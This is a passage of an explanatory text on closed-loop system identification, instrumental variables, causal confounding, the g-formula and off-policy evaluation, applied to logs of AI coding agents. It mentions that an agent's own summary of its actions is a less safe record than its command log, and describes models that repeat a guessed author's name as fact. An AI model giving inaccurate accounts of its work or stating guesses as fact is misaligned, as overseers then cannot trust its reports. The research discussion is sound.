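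In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Vittorio Lippi calls the conflict between stability and learning an "identifiability trap". Lippi simulates a joint with a nonlinear spring. At each step the joint's displacement x becomes 1.05·x + 0.15·x³, plus the control action and a random shock of about 0.025. An ordinary controller first moves the joint back and forth, by about 0.3 either way, for 150 steps. During these movements the cubic term adds at most about 0.004, far less than the random shocks, whereas it would add 1.2 at a displacement of 2.

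A small neural network learns from this gentle record, and fits it with a mean squared error of only 0.0001. It then assists the controller in following much larger movements. With its weights frozen, the joint went out of control in 64 of 100 runs. The remaining 36 gave these average errors:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
| --- | --- |
| Original controller alone | 0.204 |
| With the frozen network | 0.122 |
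| With a network that keeps learning in limited steps | 0.004 |
| With a network that learns too slowly | 0.710 |
| With a network that learns fast and without limits | 19.3 |

A version that corrected for the feedback while learning and was then frozen still distorted the size of the movements by 48%, so removing bias from the training data was not enough.

The paper attributes these failures to deployment itself, since a network that acts on a system changes the states the system visits. But the simulation also switched from small movements to large ones at deployment, so it does not show how much of the failure came from the network's own actions. It does show that a model can fit its training record almost perfectly and still miss the term that matters most later. The network that kept learning may not have found that term either, since the paper describes it as adapting to the current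 part of the movement and forgetting the rest. A later section describes other learners that stop exploring and settle permanently on a wrong belief.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model might forecast well, but its coefficients partly reflected the policy in force when the data were collected, so a new policy would change them.

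One of the examples concerns inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of their own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. Sellers therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Suppose output rises above its trend by half a percent for each point of unexpected inflation, and people expect the usual 2%. The data then follow the line

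output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

A government that relied on this line to keep output 1% above trend with permanent inflation of 4% would lose the gain once people expected 4%, because the last term would become −2. The old policy was part of the line's constant, much as k is part of a − bk. Policy also affects the slope. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers learn to read less into a rise in their own price and respond less to it.

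The resulting errors can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one, so firms hurry to invest before it ends. He calculated that the credit would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as predicted by a standard estimate that treated it as permanent, though probably somewhat less with realistic delays.

The balancing machine's a and b stay the same when the engineer changes k, so two settings of k are enough to recover them. People, however, change their behaviour when they understand that policy has changed. Lucas therefore proposed estimating how their behaviour depends on the policy rule, and thought this feasible only for rules that the public knows and understands.

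### When a model of the loop is enough

A forecaster doesn't need to tell the two models apart while the policy stays the same, as the thermostat's −2/3 illustrates. The machine's carry-over of 0.5 at k = 0.8 also gives the best possible forecast of the next tilt from the current one, and knowing a and b separately would not improve it. Lucas accepted that his critique only occasionally affects short-term forecasts, and noted that forecasters did well partly because they kept adjusting their equations to recent errors.

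A small policy change may also do little harm. If k falls from 0.8 to 0.75, the two models of the machine predict carry-overs of 0.525 and 0.55, and both are stable. This assumes that the system does not react to the change, but people can react immediately. For example, an income tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary changes at once how much of their income people spend.

The conditions around the loop must also stay the same. For example, the slope fitted to a thermostat's record changes if someone stops nudging the heater. Lippi's frozen network failed on movements larger than any it had learned from. A company could use last month's logs to forecast how often a coding agent will fail next month if the agent, its instructions and the mix of tasks stay the same.

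An adaptive controller cannot rely on the forecaster's argument, because it uses its model to change its own policy. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) concludes that a model identified under one controller is valid only for a limited range of others, and that a change that an adaptive method recommends may make the loop unstable.

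## Repairs from control theory

An outside signal can make b identifiable, but least squares may still give the wrong value because it uses all the variation in the action, including the part that comes from the disturbance. Control engineers have three families of methods for such records: direct, indirect and joint input-output. They differ mainly in what the analyst has to know beforehand.

The heated room can illustrate all three. As before, each extra kilowatt adds 2 degrees (b = 2) and the thermostat adds 1.5 kilowatts for each degree of cold (k = 1.5). Every day someone also tosses a coin, and adds 2 kilowatts to the thermostat's setting for heads or takes 2 away for tails. Four days cover every combination of cold or mild weather with heads or tails:

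| Weather (v) | Coin (r) | Heat (u) | Temperature (y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| −4 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| +4 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| +4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Least squares on the last two columns gives a slope of −0.4.

### The direct method

The direct method uses only u and y, so the analyst does not need to know the controller or record the coin tosses, and the controller can be arbitrarily complex. According to Enqvist, the method also has the best possible accuracy if its models of the system and the disturbance can match the true ones.

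But it depends on a correct noise model, and in this room it fails with any noise model, because the loop has no delay.

An analyst who does not know the form of the disturbance can use a very flexible model. With enough past inputs and outputs as predictors, least squares can approximate any linear system and its disturbance. Enqvist fits a model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs to the 10,000 closed-loop samples described earlier, and the result is fairly accurate. Reducing that model to first order, the system's true order, makes it more accurate.

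### The indirect method

The indirect method first estimates the effect of r on y. On heads, r is 4 kilowatts higher than on tails and the average temperature is 2 degrees higher, so the slope g is 0.5 degrees per kilowatt. The weather did not influence the coin, so this first step is an ordinary open-loop problem, and any open-loop method works, even with a crude noise model.

The second step uses the known controller to solve for b. In this loop g = b / (1 + b·k), so

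1/b = 1/g − k

which gives 1/b = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and b = 2.

Any error in k causes an error of the same size in the estimate of 1/b. If the thermostat adds 1.4 kilowatts per degree but its manual lists 1.5, the estimate of b is 2.5. Strong feedback makes this much worse. If the true k is 20 and the assumed k is 20.4, an error of only 2%, the estimate is 10.

Real controllers rarely behave exactly as documented. A heater has a maximum power, and many controllers include logic that stops the integral term from building up a huge correction while the heater is at that limit. *Virtual Closed Loop Identification*, by Agüero, Goodwin and Van den Hof, states that such nonlinear features make the usual indirect methods unusable on many problems.

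Their alternative is to assume a simple controller that roughly matches the real one. The analyst uses u and y to calculate the outside signal the assumed controller would have needed, and treats that signal as the input. In the heated room this signal is u + k·y, which equals r if the assumed k is right. The remaining bias is small at any frequency where either the noise model or the assumed controller is close to the truth.

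Agüero and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated records of 10,000 points each. The bias was small, even though their assumed controller matched the real one only for slow changes and they did not model the disturbance. On the same problem, the direct method was unbiased only when its noise model was as complex as the true one.

The indirect method needs informative data too. Pelckmans (2010) notes in a lecture at Uppsala that its identifiability conditions are the same as the direct method's.

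### The joint method and instrumental variables

Joint input-output methods treat both u and y as responses to r. The average temperature is 2 degrees higher on heads than on tails, and the average heat is 1 kilowatt higher, so each kilowatt adds 2 degrees.

This works because r is independent of the disturbance. Taking the covariance of each side of y = b·u + v with r gives

cov(y, r) = b·cov(u, r) + cov(v, r)

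The last term is zero, so

cov(y, r) / cov(u, r) = b

This calculation does not use the thermostat's equation, so the analyst does not need to know k, and the thermostat's rule need not be linear. If a system responds differently to slow and fast changes, computing the same ratio at each frequency gives the system's response at that frequency.

Economists call r an instrument and this ratio the instrumental-variable estimator. An instrument has to be independent of the disturbance, affect the action, and affect the output only through the action. If the person tossing the coin cheats towards heads on cold days, r is no longer independent of the weather. If that person also opens a window after every tails, r affects the temperature through the window as well. We can tell from the record whether r affects the action, but not whether it meets the other two conditions.

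How strongly r moves the action determines how much data the analyst needs. In the table, r changes by 4 kilowatts between tails and heads, but the heat changes by only 1, because the thermostat takes back the rest. In general a fraction 1/(1 + b·k) of each nudge survives. With N days of data, and a reasonably strong instrument, the typical error of the estimate is about

(typical size of v / typical size of r) · (1 + b·k) / √N

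After 100 days, the estimate's typical error is 0.8 degrees per kilowatt, compared with 0.2 when a coin alone sets the heater. With k at 20, feedback cancels all but 1/41 of each nudge, and getting the error down to 0.8 takes about 100 times as many days.

If the instrument is weaker still, chance correlations between the coin and the weather dominate both covariances, and the estimate tends towards −1/k, the error that the instrument was supposed to remove. The denominator can also come close to zero by chance, which produces enormous estimates. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes joint methods for having theoretically unbounded variance when data are limited.

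The two-stage method uses the same idea. The analyst first fits u to r and keeps only the part of the heat that the coin accounts for, which is +0.5 on heads days and −0.5 on tails days. Fitting y to that part gives a slope of 2. For a single number like b, this is the same as taking the ratio, and economists call it two-stage least squares. For a system with memory, the analyst doesn't have to divide one estimated model by another.

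### How the methods compare

On the Linköping record of 10,000 samples, the system is first-order, the disturbance is second-order, and the controller combines proportional and integral control. Enqvist gives these results:

| Method | Model of the disturbance | Estimate of the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, with an output-error model | white noise added to the output | biased |
| Direct, with a Box-Jenkins model | separate noise filter of the right order | accurate |
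| Two-stage, with an output-error model | white noise added to the output | accurate |

The two-stage method works with the same simple model that fails when fitted directly, but unlike the direct method, it needs a record of r.

Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found that the direct method, the two-stage method and two other methods that use r give estimates with the same variance. In each case, only the part of the action that comes from the outside signal reduces the variance. If feedback supplies 90% of the action's power at some frequency, the variance there is ten times that of an open-loop experiment with the same total power.

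Enqvist, by contrast, describes the indirect and joint methods as typically less accurate than the direct one. The two accounts are compatible because the equality holds for large models fitted to far larger data records. Gevers and colleagues warn that this setting may hide differences between the methods, which can be significant when the controller includes integral control. If the noise model is wrong, though, the direct method's lower variance is of little use.

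### Unstable and nonlinear systems

*Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* uses an injected signal as an instrument on systems that are unstable without their controller. Suppose a tilt doubles at every step, so that x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + u(t). The effect of each push then grows without limit, and a model that lists the effects of past pushes needs ever larger coefficients. But the same equation also implies

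x(t) = −u(t)/2 − u(t+1)/4 − u(t+2)/8 − …

with coefficients that shrink. The method therefore fits the output to future actions as well as past ones. This is only a way of writing the model, and does not mean that future pushes cause present tilts.

The analyst need not know the controller, which can be nonlinear as long as it reacts only to past outputs and keeps the loop stable. The paper proves that, for a long enough record and with high probability, the error is at most

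C / √(λ·N)

Here N is the number of samples, λ measures the strength of the instrument, and C depends on the noise and on how many coefficients the model keeps. A weaker instrument also requires a longer record. For nonlinear controllers, the proof also requires that averages over the record settle close to their long-run values, which stability alone does not guarantee.

In simulations with eight controllers, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√N for all of them. A controller that only just stabilised the system needed substantially more samples than a good one. However, the tests are less demanding than the theory. In the main simulation, the controller acts on the exact state and the only noise the paper describes is measurement error, so the noise never reaches the action and there is no feedback bias to remove. For real data from a hair dryer and the arm of a CD player, the paper uses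 least squares instead of the instrument.

In a linear loop, the effects of the coin and the weather add up, so the weather averages out. Nonlinear systems are harder because the two effects can interact. If the output were (r + v)², for example, its average for a given r would be r² plus the variance of v, and no amount of data would remove the extra term.

Boroujeni and colleagues adapt the indirect method to neural networks. Their model joins a copy of the known controller to a network that is stable by construction. Under mild conditions on the controller, models of this form represent exactly the systems that the controller can stabilise. Training then consists of fitting how the network responds to r.

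*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* extends this work and reports that its estimate converges to the truth only in the linear case. In nonlinear systems a bias remains, roughly proportional to the square of the noise when the noise is small.

One of its tests uses a system whose state more than triples at each step without control. Each method was trained 40 times. The real controller failed to stabilise the fitted model in 25% of runs with a standard direct fit and in none with the new method. Every direct fit also missed the system's instability.

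Another test used a simulated robot and scored models on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. As the noise level rose from 0.1 to 2, the new type of model's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0 with direct training, but only from 86.7 to 60.9 with indirect training. With a weak outside signal, a directly trained model passed a test with the controller in place but scored −28 without it. Indirect training requires an exact copy of the controller, which was available because these were simulations.

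### When a closed-loop experiment is the better one

Opening the loop is not always best, even where it is safe. *Choosing Between Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Linear System Identification* (Agüero and Goodwin, 2007) shows that, for broad classes of linear systems, an open-loop experiment is best when the experimenter must limit the input, and a closed-loop experiment is best when the experimenter must limit the power of the output.

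Suppose the tenants will accept temperatures that typically stray 2 degrees from the target. In an open loop, the weather alone moves the room's temperature by 4 degrees, so the landlord cannot run the experiment. With k at 1.5, the thermostat cuts the weather's effect to 1 degree. Feedback also weakens the effect of each nudge, but it allows larger ones, so the landlord can use random nudges of about 3.5 kilowatts. After 100 days, the instrumental-variable estimate of b is typically off by about 0.46.

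The best experiment also depends on the purpose of the model. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, judge an experiment by how well the controller designed from it performs. This criterion can favour data collected under feedback. For example, a record of the balancing machine made at k = 0.8 is very informative about a − 0.8b, and an engineer who intends to run the machine near that setting can tolerate errors in a and b that cancel in this combination.

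Their result requires a model that can match the true system and a design that depends smoothly on both the system and the disturbance. The smoothness requirement rules out several common design methods. If the design depends on the system alone, an open-loop experiment is best.

Choosing a controller for the experiment is also circular, because the best choice depends on the unknown system. For two common types of design, the best choice is the controller the engineer is trying to find. Hjalmarsson and colleagues propose using the first part of the experiment to identify a rough model in open loop, designing a controller from it, and collecting the rest of the data with that controller running. With enough data, this gives a better final controller than an open-loop experiment of the same total length.

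### Dual control

Sobolic, Aljanaideh and Bernstein (2018) point out in *A numerical investigation of direct and indirect closed-loop architectures* that adding an outside signal makes identification more accurate but disrupts the performance of the loop. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, gave this trade-off its classic form in papers that began to appear in 1960. He called the problem dual control because each action both steers the system and reveals something about it.

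Suppose a room is 1 degree too cold, and its only control is an unlabelled lever. Moving the lever by u changes that day's temperature by either +u or −u degrees, with equal probability. The squared error is then (1 − u)² or (1 + u)², which averages 1 + u². A controller that minimises today's expected squared error therefore leaves the lever alone. This gives no information about which direction warms the room, so the controller does the same every day, and the expected squared error totals 10 over ten days.

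A push of 0.1 raises today's expected loss from 1 to 1.01, but the controller learns from it which way the lever works. It can then hit the target on the other nine days, so the ten-day total is 1.01. If random shocks also move the temperature, the effect of a 0.1 push may be too small to detect, and the controller has to weigh the added loss from a larger push against the value of clearer evidence about the lever's direction.

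Feldbaum's optimal controller keeps a probability for every possible version of the system. It chooses each action to minimise the expected loss over the remaining steps, taking into account how the information gained will improve later actions. An ordinary adaptive controller acts as if its latest estimate were correct and learns only as a by-product, and one result is the bursts described earlier.

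The exact solution can be computed only for very small problems, because the number of possible future beliefs grows so fast. Engineers therefore use approximations. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification* (2025) updates the added signal during the experiment to keep it informative while limiting its effect on the output. The resulting experiments were as informative as those using a standard random two-level signal without that limit.

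### Which requirements an AI agent could meet

An AI agent's controller is its policy. A developer who has the model's weights can compute the probability of each action in each recorded situation, which is more than most engineers know about a human operator. An outside evaluator usually cannot compute these probabilities. A new prompt or model version also changes the policy.

Even when the policy is known exactly, the indirect method is hard to use with a controller that reads and writes text, because the step that solves for b has no simple counterpart. The neural version only requires running a copy of the controller inside the model, which is possible with an agent but takes a lot of compute. However, its stability guarantee assumes that a small change in what the controller observes causes at most a proportionate change in what it does. A coding agent can violate this assumption, since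 a single word in an error message can completely change what it does next.

A correct noise model is the least realistic requirement. The disturbance in a coding agent's record includes the difficulty of the task, the quality of the existing code and the habits of the user. These vary between runs, and there is little reason to expect a simple filter to describe them, which counts heavily against the direct method.

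A measured outside signal is much easier to provide. A company could toss a coin to decide whether its coding agent runs an extra round of tests, and record both the toss and what the agent did. The instrumental-variable estimator can then be used without knowing the agent's policy, but if testing helps some tasks more than others, a single ratio gives only an average effect.

The conditions on an instrument still apply. An instruction to test more might also make the agent write more careful code, and the coin would then affect the number of bugs by a second route. An agent told to skip the tests might check its work in some other way, much as the thermostat takes back most of a nudge. The random draws by which a language model picks its words are an outside signal as well, but they influence everything that the agent does and so cannot isolate the effect of one action. (A later section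 deals with randomised interventions in agents' runs.)

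## Confounding by what the agent knew

An agent usually acts on what it has seen, so its actions carry information about what it saw. For example, if a coding agent calls a debugging tool mostly on tasks that look hard, a tool call in the log is a sign that the task was hard. The call no longer indicates difficulty if a developer forces it on every task.

Statisticians write P(success | tool) for the success rate among tasks where the agent called the tool, and P(success | do(tool)) for the success rate if someone made it call the tool on every task. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits the do(…) notation to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It represents an intervention that removes the usual influences on the action and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The landlord who capped the heater needed the slope that applies when someone sets the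 heat, but used one estimated from observing it.

Using observational data to predict the effect of setting a variable always requires assumptions about which variables influence which others. Pearl (2009) emphasizes these assumptions in *Causal inference in statistics*.

### Translating from control theory

Control theory and causal inference use different words for much the same things:

| Control theory | Causal inference | For a coding agent |
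| --- | --- | --- |
| disturbance that the controller reacts to | confounder | how hard the task is |
| outside signal | instrument | a coin toss that prompts a tool call |
| controller | rule for assigning treatment | the agent's policy |

A disturbance is a confounder only if it also influences the action. For example, the weather is not a confounder when a coin flip determines the heater setting.

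*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) explains that when effects vary from case to case, the instrumental-variable ratio gives the average effect only for cases in which the instrument changes the action, and only if the instrument pushes the action in the same direction in all of those cases.

Cycles are another difficulty. Causal diagrams usually contain none, but in a heated room the temperature affects the heating and the heating affects the temperature. Hernán and Robins divide time into steps and draw each variable once per step, so that Monday's temperature affects Tuesday's heating, which affects Wednesday's temperature. They do not consider this a practical limitation, because the steps can be as short as the data require, and monthly steps are short enough for patients who see a doctor once a month.

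It becomes a limitation when each record covers more time than the loop takes to respond, as with daily averages from a thermostat that reacts within minutes. Agents' logs are often better. A coding agent acts in turns, so a log of every command and result shows which came first. A log that keeps only totals for each task, such as the number of tests run and bugs found, loses that order and reintroduces the cycle.

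### A tool that seems to do harm

Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are hard. The agent calls its debugging tool on 10% of easy tasks and 90% of hard ones. Over 2,000 tasks, the successes are:

| Tasks | With the tool | Without the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 450 of 900 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| All | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) | 830 of 1,000 (83%) |

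The tool helps on easy tasks and helps more on hard ones, yet the bottom row makes it look harmful. A developer who removed the tool because of that row would lower the overall success rate from 69% to 55%.

The bottom row misleads because 90% of the tasks in its "with" column are hard, compared with 50% of all tasks. Seeing and setting use the same two success rates with different weights:

P(success | tool) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.545

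P(success | do(tool)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

The same calculation for tasks without the tool gives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. The tool therefore raises the success rate by 17.5 percentage points. This method, called adjusting for difficulty, works only because the agent sometimes skips the tool on hard tasks and sometimes calls it on easy ones.

Companies that run several language models face the same problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes routers, programs that assign each query to a model. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than the smaller one.

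Now suppose the log does not record difficulty. Only the bottom row of the table is left, and quite different situations would produce it:

| Situation | Success if the agent always calls the tool | Success if it never does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent calls the tool mostly on hard tasks, and the tool helps | 0.725 | 0.55 |
| The agent calls the tool on tasks that succeed 54.5% of the time with or without it, and the other tasks succeed 83% of the time either way | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |
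| A coin decides when to call the tool, and the tool does harm | 0.545 | 0.83 |

All three predict the same log, so a longer log would not distinguish them, as with the two models of the balancing machine. The analyst has to find out what the agent was responding to, add an outside signal, or accept a range of possible answers, as the next section describes.

A language model chooses each action using the text in its context and a random draw. A complete log of that text therefore contains whatever led the agent to call the tool, apart from the random draw, so researchers don't need to measure the task's difficulty separately. Doctors are harder to study in this respect because they may notice things they never write down.

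Logs may leave out some of the text, such as retrieved documents or the model's reasoning. Missing reasoning is a confounder too, because an agent that has already worked out where the bug is may be less likely to call the tool and more likely to succeed. Even with complete logs, the analyst has to decide which features of the text matter, because hardly any two texts are alike. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to adjust for a router's choices.

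### When an action changes what the agent sees next

When an agent makes a series of choices, confounding distorts predictions at every step. In an example by Rawat, an owner repeatedly decides whether to keep or replace an engine. A hidden grade, drawn again each period, affects both the owner's choice and the chance that a low-mileage engine wears out. In a given period, 50% of low-mileage engines would wear out if the owner always kept them, but 60% of those the owner chooses to keep wear out.

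An analyst who uses the 60% estimates the long-run value of a simple replacement policy at 4.74, but the true value is 5.34. If the record includes the grade, adjusting for it removes nearly all of this error.

An agent's earlier actions usually affect what it sees later, unlike in that example, where the grade does not depend on the owner's earlier choices. A coding agent might read the documentation, write some code, run a test, and rewrite the code if the test fails. The test result is a confounder for the decision to rewrite, because it influences that decision and also reflects how hard the task is, but it also depends on whether the agent read the documentation.

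Hernán and Robins show what this does to an analysis, using an invented trial of 32,000 people with HIV. A fair coin decides who gets treatment in the first month. Doctors then measure each person's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. In the second month, chance again decides who gets treatment, with a probability of 40% for people with a high count and 80% for people with a low one. At the end, everyone gets a health score. The treatment raises the cell count but has no effect at all on the final score:

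```
first treatment A0 ---> cell count L1 ---> second treatment A1
                              ^
                              |
                       immune damage U ---> final health Y
```

The arrows show what influences what. Nobody measures the immune damage U. These are the results:

| First treatment | Cell count | People | Share given the second treatment | Average final health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
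| No | High | 4,000 | 40% | 84 |
| No | Low | 12,000 | 80% | 52 |
| Yes | High | 8,000 | 40% | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 8,000 | 80% | 44 |

Within each row, people who got the second treatment scored the same on average as people who did not.

A researcher who ignores the cell count finds that people treated both times average 54.7 and people never treated average 68, a difference of −13.3. The treatment looks harmful because sicker people, those with a low count, were more likely to get the second dose. They made up two thirds of the people treated both times, compared with half of everyone who got the first dose.

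The usual remedy is to compare people who have the same cell count. Among those with a high count, people treated both times average 76 and people never treated average 84. Among those with a low count, the averages are 44 and 52. The difference is −8 in both groups, which is still wrong.

This time the error comes from the first treatment. Since treatment raises the count, a treated person with a low count probably has worse immune damage than an untreated person with the same count. Comparing people with equal counts therefore means comparing sicker treated people with healthier untreated ones. In the diagram, two arrows meet at the cell count, which makes it what statisticians call a collider. Holding a collider fixed creates a link between its causes.

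According to Hernán and Robins, adjusting for the cell count by ordinary regression or matching has the same fault. If the count also affected final health, adjusting for it would remove the part of the first treatment's effect that works through the count, adding to the error. Robins's 1986 paper on workplace exposure addressed this problem, with a worker's health in place of the cell count.

An analyst of the coding agent's logs can also make this mistake by looking only at tasks with failed tests. A test that fails after the agent has read the documentation suggests a harder task than one that fails without any reading, so reading would seem to lower the chance of success among these tasks.

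### The g-formula

Robins's solution, the g-formula, uses the cell count without holding it fixed. It takes the average health at each count and weights it by how common that count is among everyone who got the same first treatment:

never treat: 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60

always treat: 0.50 × 76 + 0.50 × 44 = 60

The difference is 0, which is the right answer. For a longer series of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, the average outcome under a fixed plan is

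Σ E[Y | all actions and observations] · P(l₁ | a₀) · P(l₂ | a₀, a₁, l₁) · …

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of observations l₁, l₂, ….

Hernán and Robins suggest thinking of the formula as a simulation. Each step takes the action the plan requires, then draws the next observation from those that followed the same history in the record. This repeats until the end of the plan. The plan can also be a policy that responds to observations, in which case the policy determines the action at each step. Engineers do much the same when they test a new controller on a model of a machine.

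The formula is valid only under a condition called sequential exchangeability. For a strategy g, let Yᵍ be the outcome a case would have had under g. The condition is that at every step k,

Yᵍ is independent of Aₖ, given the earlier actions and all observations so far

for every history that could arise under g. In other words, among cases with the same recorded past, the next action gives no further clue to how the case would turn out under g. The HIV trial meets this condition because the probability of the second treatment depended only on the recorded cell count. In records where nobody randomised anything, the data cannot confirm it. The formula also needs some cases at every step in which the action was the one that g requires.

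The recorded past has to include earlier actions as well as observations. Hernán and Robins warn that random mistakes in recording earlier treatments, such as when patients misremember what they took, can create an apparent effect where none exists. An agent's command log is therefore a safer record of its actions than its own summary of what it did.

Some gaps in the record matter only for certain strategies. Suppose an unrecorded clinic visit influenced both the first treatment and the measured cell count, but not final health. The g-formula still correctly predicts the result of a fixed plan, such as treating in both months, but not the result of a strategy that chooses the second treatment based on the cell count. This is a problem for evaluating agents, because few useful agents follow a fixed plan.

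With 100 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ fixed plans alone, so most histories never appear in the record. The analyst then needs statistical models for the outcome and for every observation along the way, and errors in these models can bias the result. The main alternative, described in the next section, is to model the actions and reweight the recorded cases.

Methods of this kind can change the conclusion of a real study. In *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, Sterne quotes an unadjusted mortality rate ratio of 3.6 for HIV treatment, which would mean that treated patients died at 3.6 times the rate of untreated ones. Standard adjustment reduced this to 2.3. A method that weights patients by their probability of treatment at each time gave 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the treatment now appeared to save lives.

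Little of this work has been done for AI agents. Frauen and colleagues' list of open problems in evaluating them includes confounding that changes during a task and the difficulty of handling intermediate results such as tool outputs and retrieved documents.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

An agent can make the same mistake as the analyst. Developers often train a model to predict what experts do, then have it take the actions it predicts. This can go wrong if the experts knew something that isn't in the training data.

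Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on records of this expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box always held one in its training data, even though the true probability is now one half.

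Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. A model that treats its own action as evidence gives each possible θ a weight of

P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

whereas the correct weight for an action that the model set itself is

P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depended on θ. It does not belong in the second expression, because the model chose its action without access to θ. The model can therefore learn about θ only from the results of its action, not from the choice itself.

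Ortega and colleagues also try this on five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that does not know which machine is best should start by giving each a 20% chance of being the best. If it treats its own choice as evidence, its first random pick raises that machine's chance to 60% before it sees any result. If the machine then fails to pay, the chance falls to 33% instead of the correct 8%.

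Further losses reinforce the mistake. The imitator multiplies a machine's odds of being the best, relative to any one rival, by 6 when it chooses that machine, and divides them by only 3 when the machine fails to pay. Every losing play therefore doubles those odds. In three runs of 20 plays, this imitator settled on a wrong machine twice. An imitator that treated its actions as interventions rather than evidence was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs.

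Language models can do something similar with text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a human writer names a paper's author, the name is usually right because the writer looked it up. The model therefore treats Maxwell as the likely author once it has written the name, and goes on to repeat its guess as fact. A model trained on another agent's transcripts with the reasoning removed could have the same problem, because it lacks information that the other agent had.

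A larger model or more records of experts would not help, because the model already predicts the experts as well as possible without the hidden information. Ortega and colleagues expect the confounding to have a negligible effect when observations quickly reveal that information.

The proposed remedy lets the model choose its own actions during training. At each step, an expert who knows the hidden fact shows the right action, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. But the episode continues from the model's own action, so the model learns what to do after actions it chose without access to the hidden fact.

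This requires an expert on call. Recordings are not a substitute, because once the model does something the recorded expert did not do, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a situation where the hidden fact was different.

Douglas and colleagues avoid the need for an expert by training the model further on its own actions and their results. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct positions in every game, but the correct positions of the other five vary. The training data came from experts who knew the full code and never needed a second try. A model trained on these games predicted success far too confidently once it had set the last five switches.

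Training the model on its own games, with failures marked as failures, cut the measured gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became much better at predicting when it would fail, but its accuracy in finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

A related problem arises when the training data come from agents of mixed ability. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, the player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. All other sequences lose. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random and then imitates the winners. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who did so later chose a heart and lost. The model therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time, even though it would go on to play two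 more and win. It chooses its first card as if a less competent player would choose the rest.

Retraining the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining leads to the best possible policy if the task has a fixed number of steps and ends in a win or a loss, and if the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

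They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it imitate winners against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score when moving first was 0.71, which rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games.

These experiments used small games and small models, but the usual methods for turning a language model into an assistant already include training on its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest this is one reason those methods work.

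## Predicting a new policy from old records

The g-formula predicts the results of a new policy by modelling what follows each action. The main alternative is to reweight the recorded cases to resemble those the new policy would have produced. Both are forms of off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy (the target policy) would perform, using records made under another (the logging policy). A company could use these methods to compare versions of an agent without running the new ones on customers' code.

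Suppose a coding agent repairs each fault either by patching a few lines or by rewriting the whole function. Its log covers 600 small faults and 400 large ones:

| Fault | Action | How often the agent chose it | Cases | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Patch | 80% | 480 | 432 (90%) |
| Small | Rewrite | 20% | 120 | 96 (80%) |
| Large | Patch | 50% | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Large | Rewrite | 50% | 200 | 120 (60%) |

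The agent succeeded in 70.8% of cases. A new version would patch every small fault and rewrite the function for every large one, so it should succeed in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of cases.

Keeping only the cases where the old agent did what the new one would do overestimates the new agent's success rate, because small faults make up 71% of those cases, compared with 60% of all cases. This method gives 552 successes in 680 cases, or 81%.

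### Weighting, modelling and combining the two

Importance weighting corrects the mix by giving each case the weight

w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

Here x is what the agent saw and a is what it did. The target policy would take that action with probability π, and the logging policy took it with probability μ, which statisticians call the propensity. The estimate is the average of w·Y over all cases, where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

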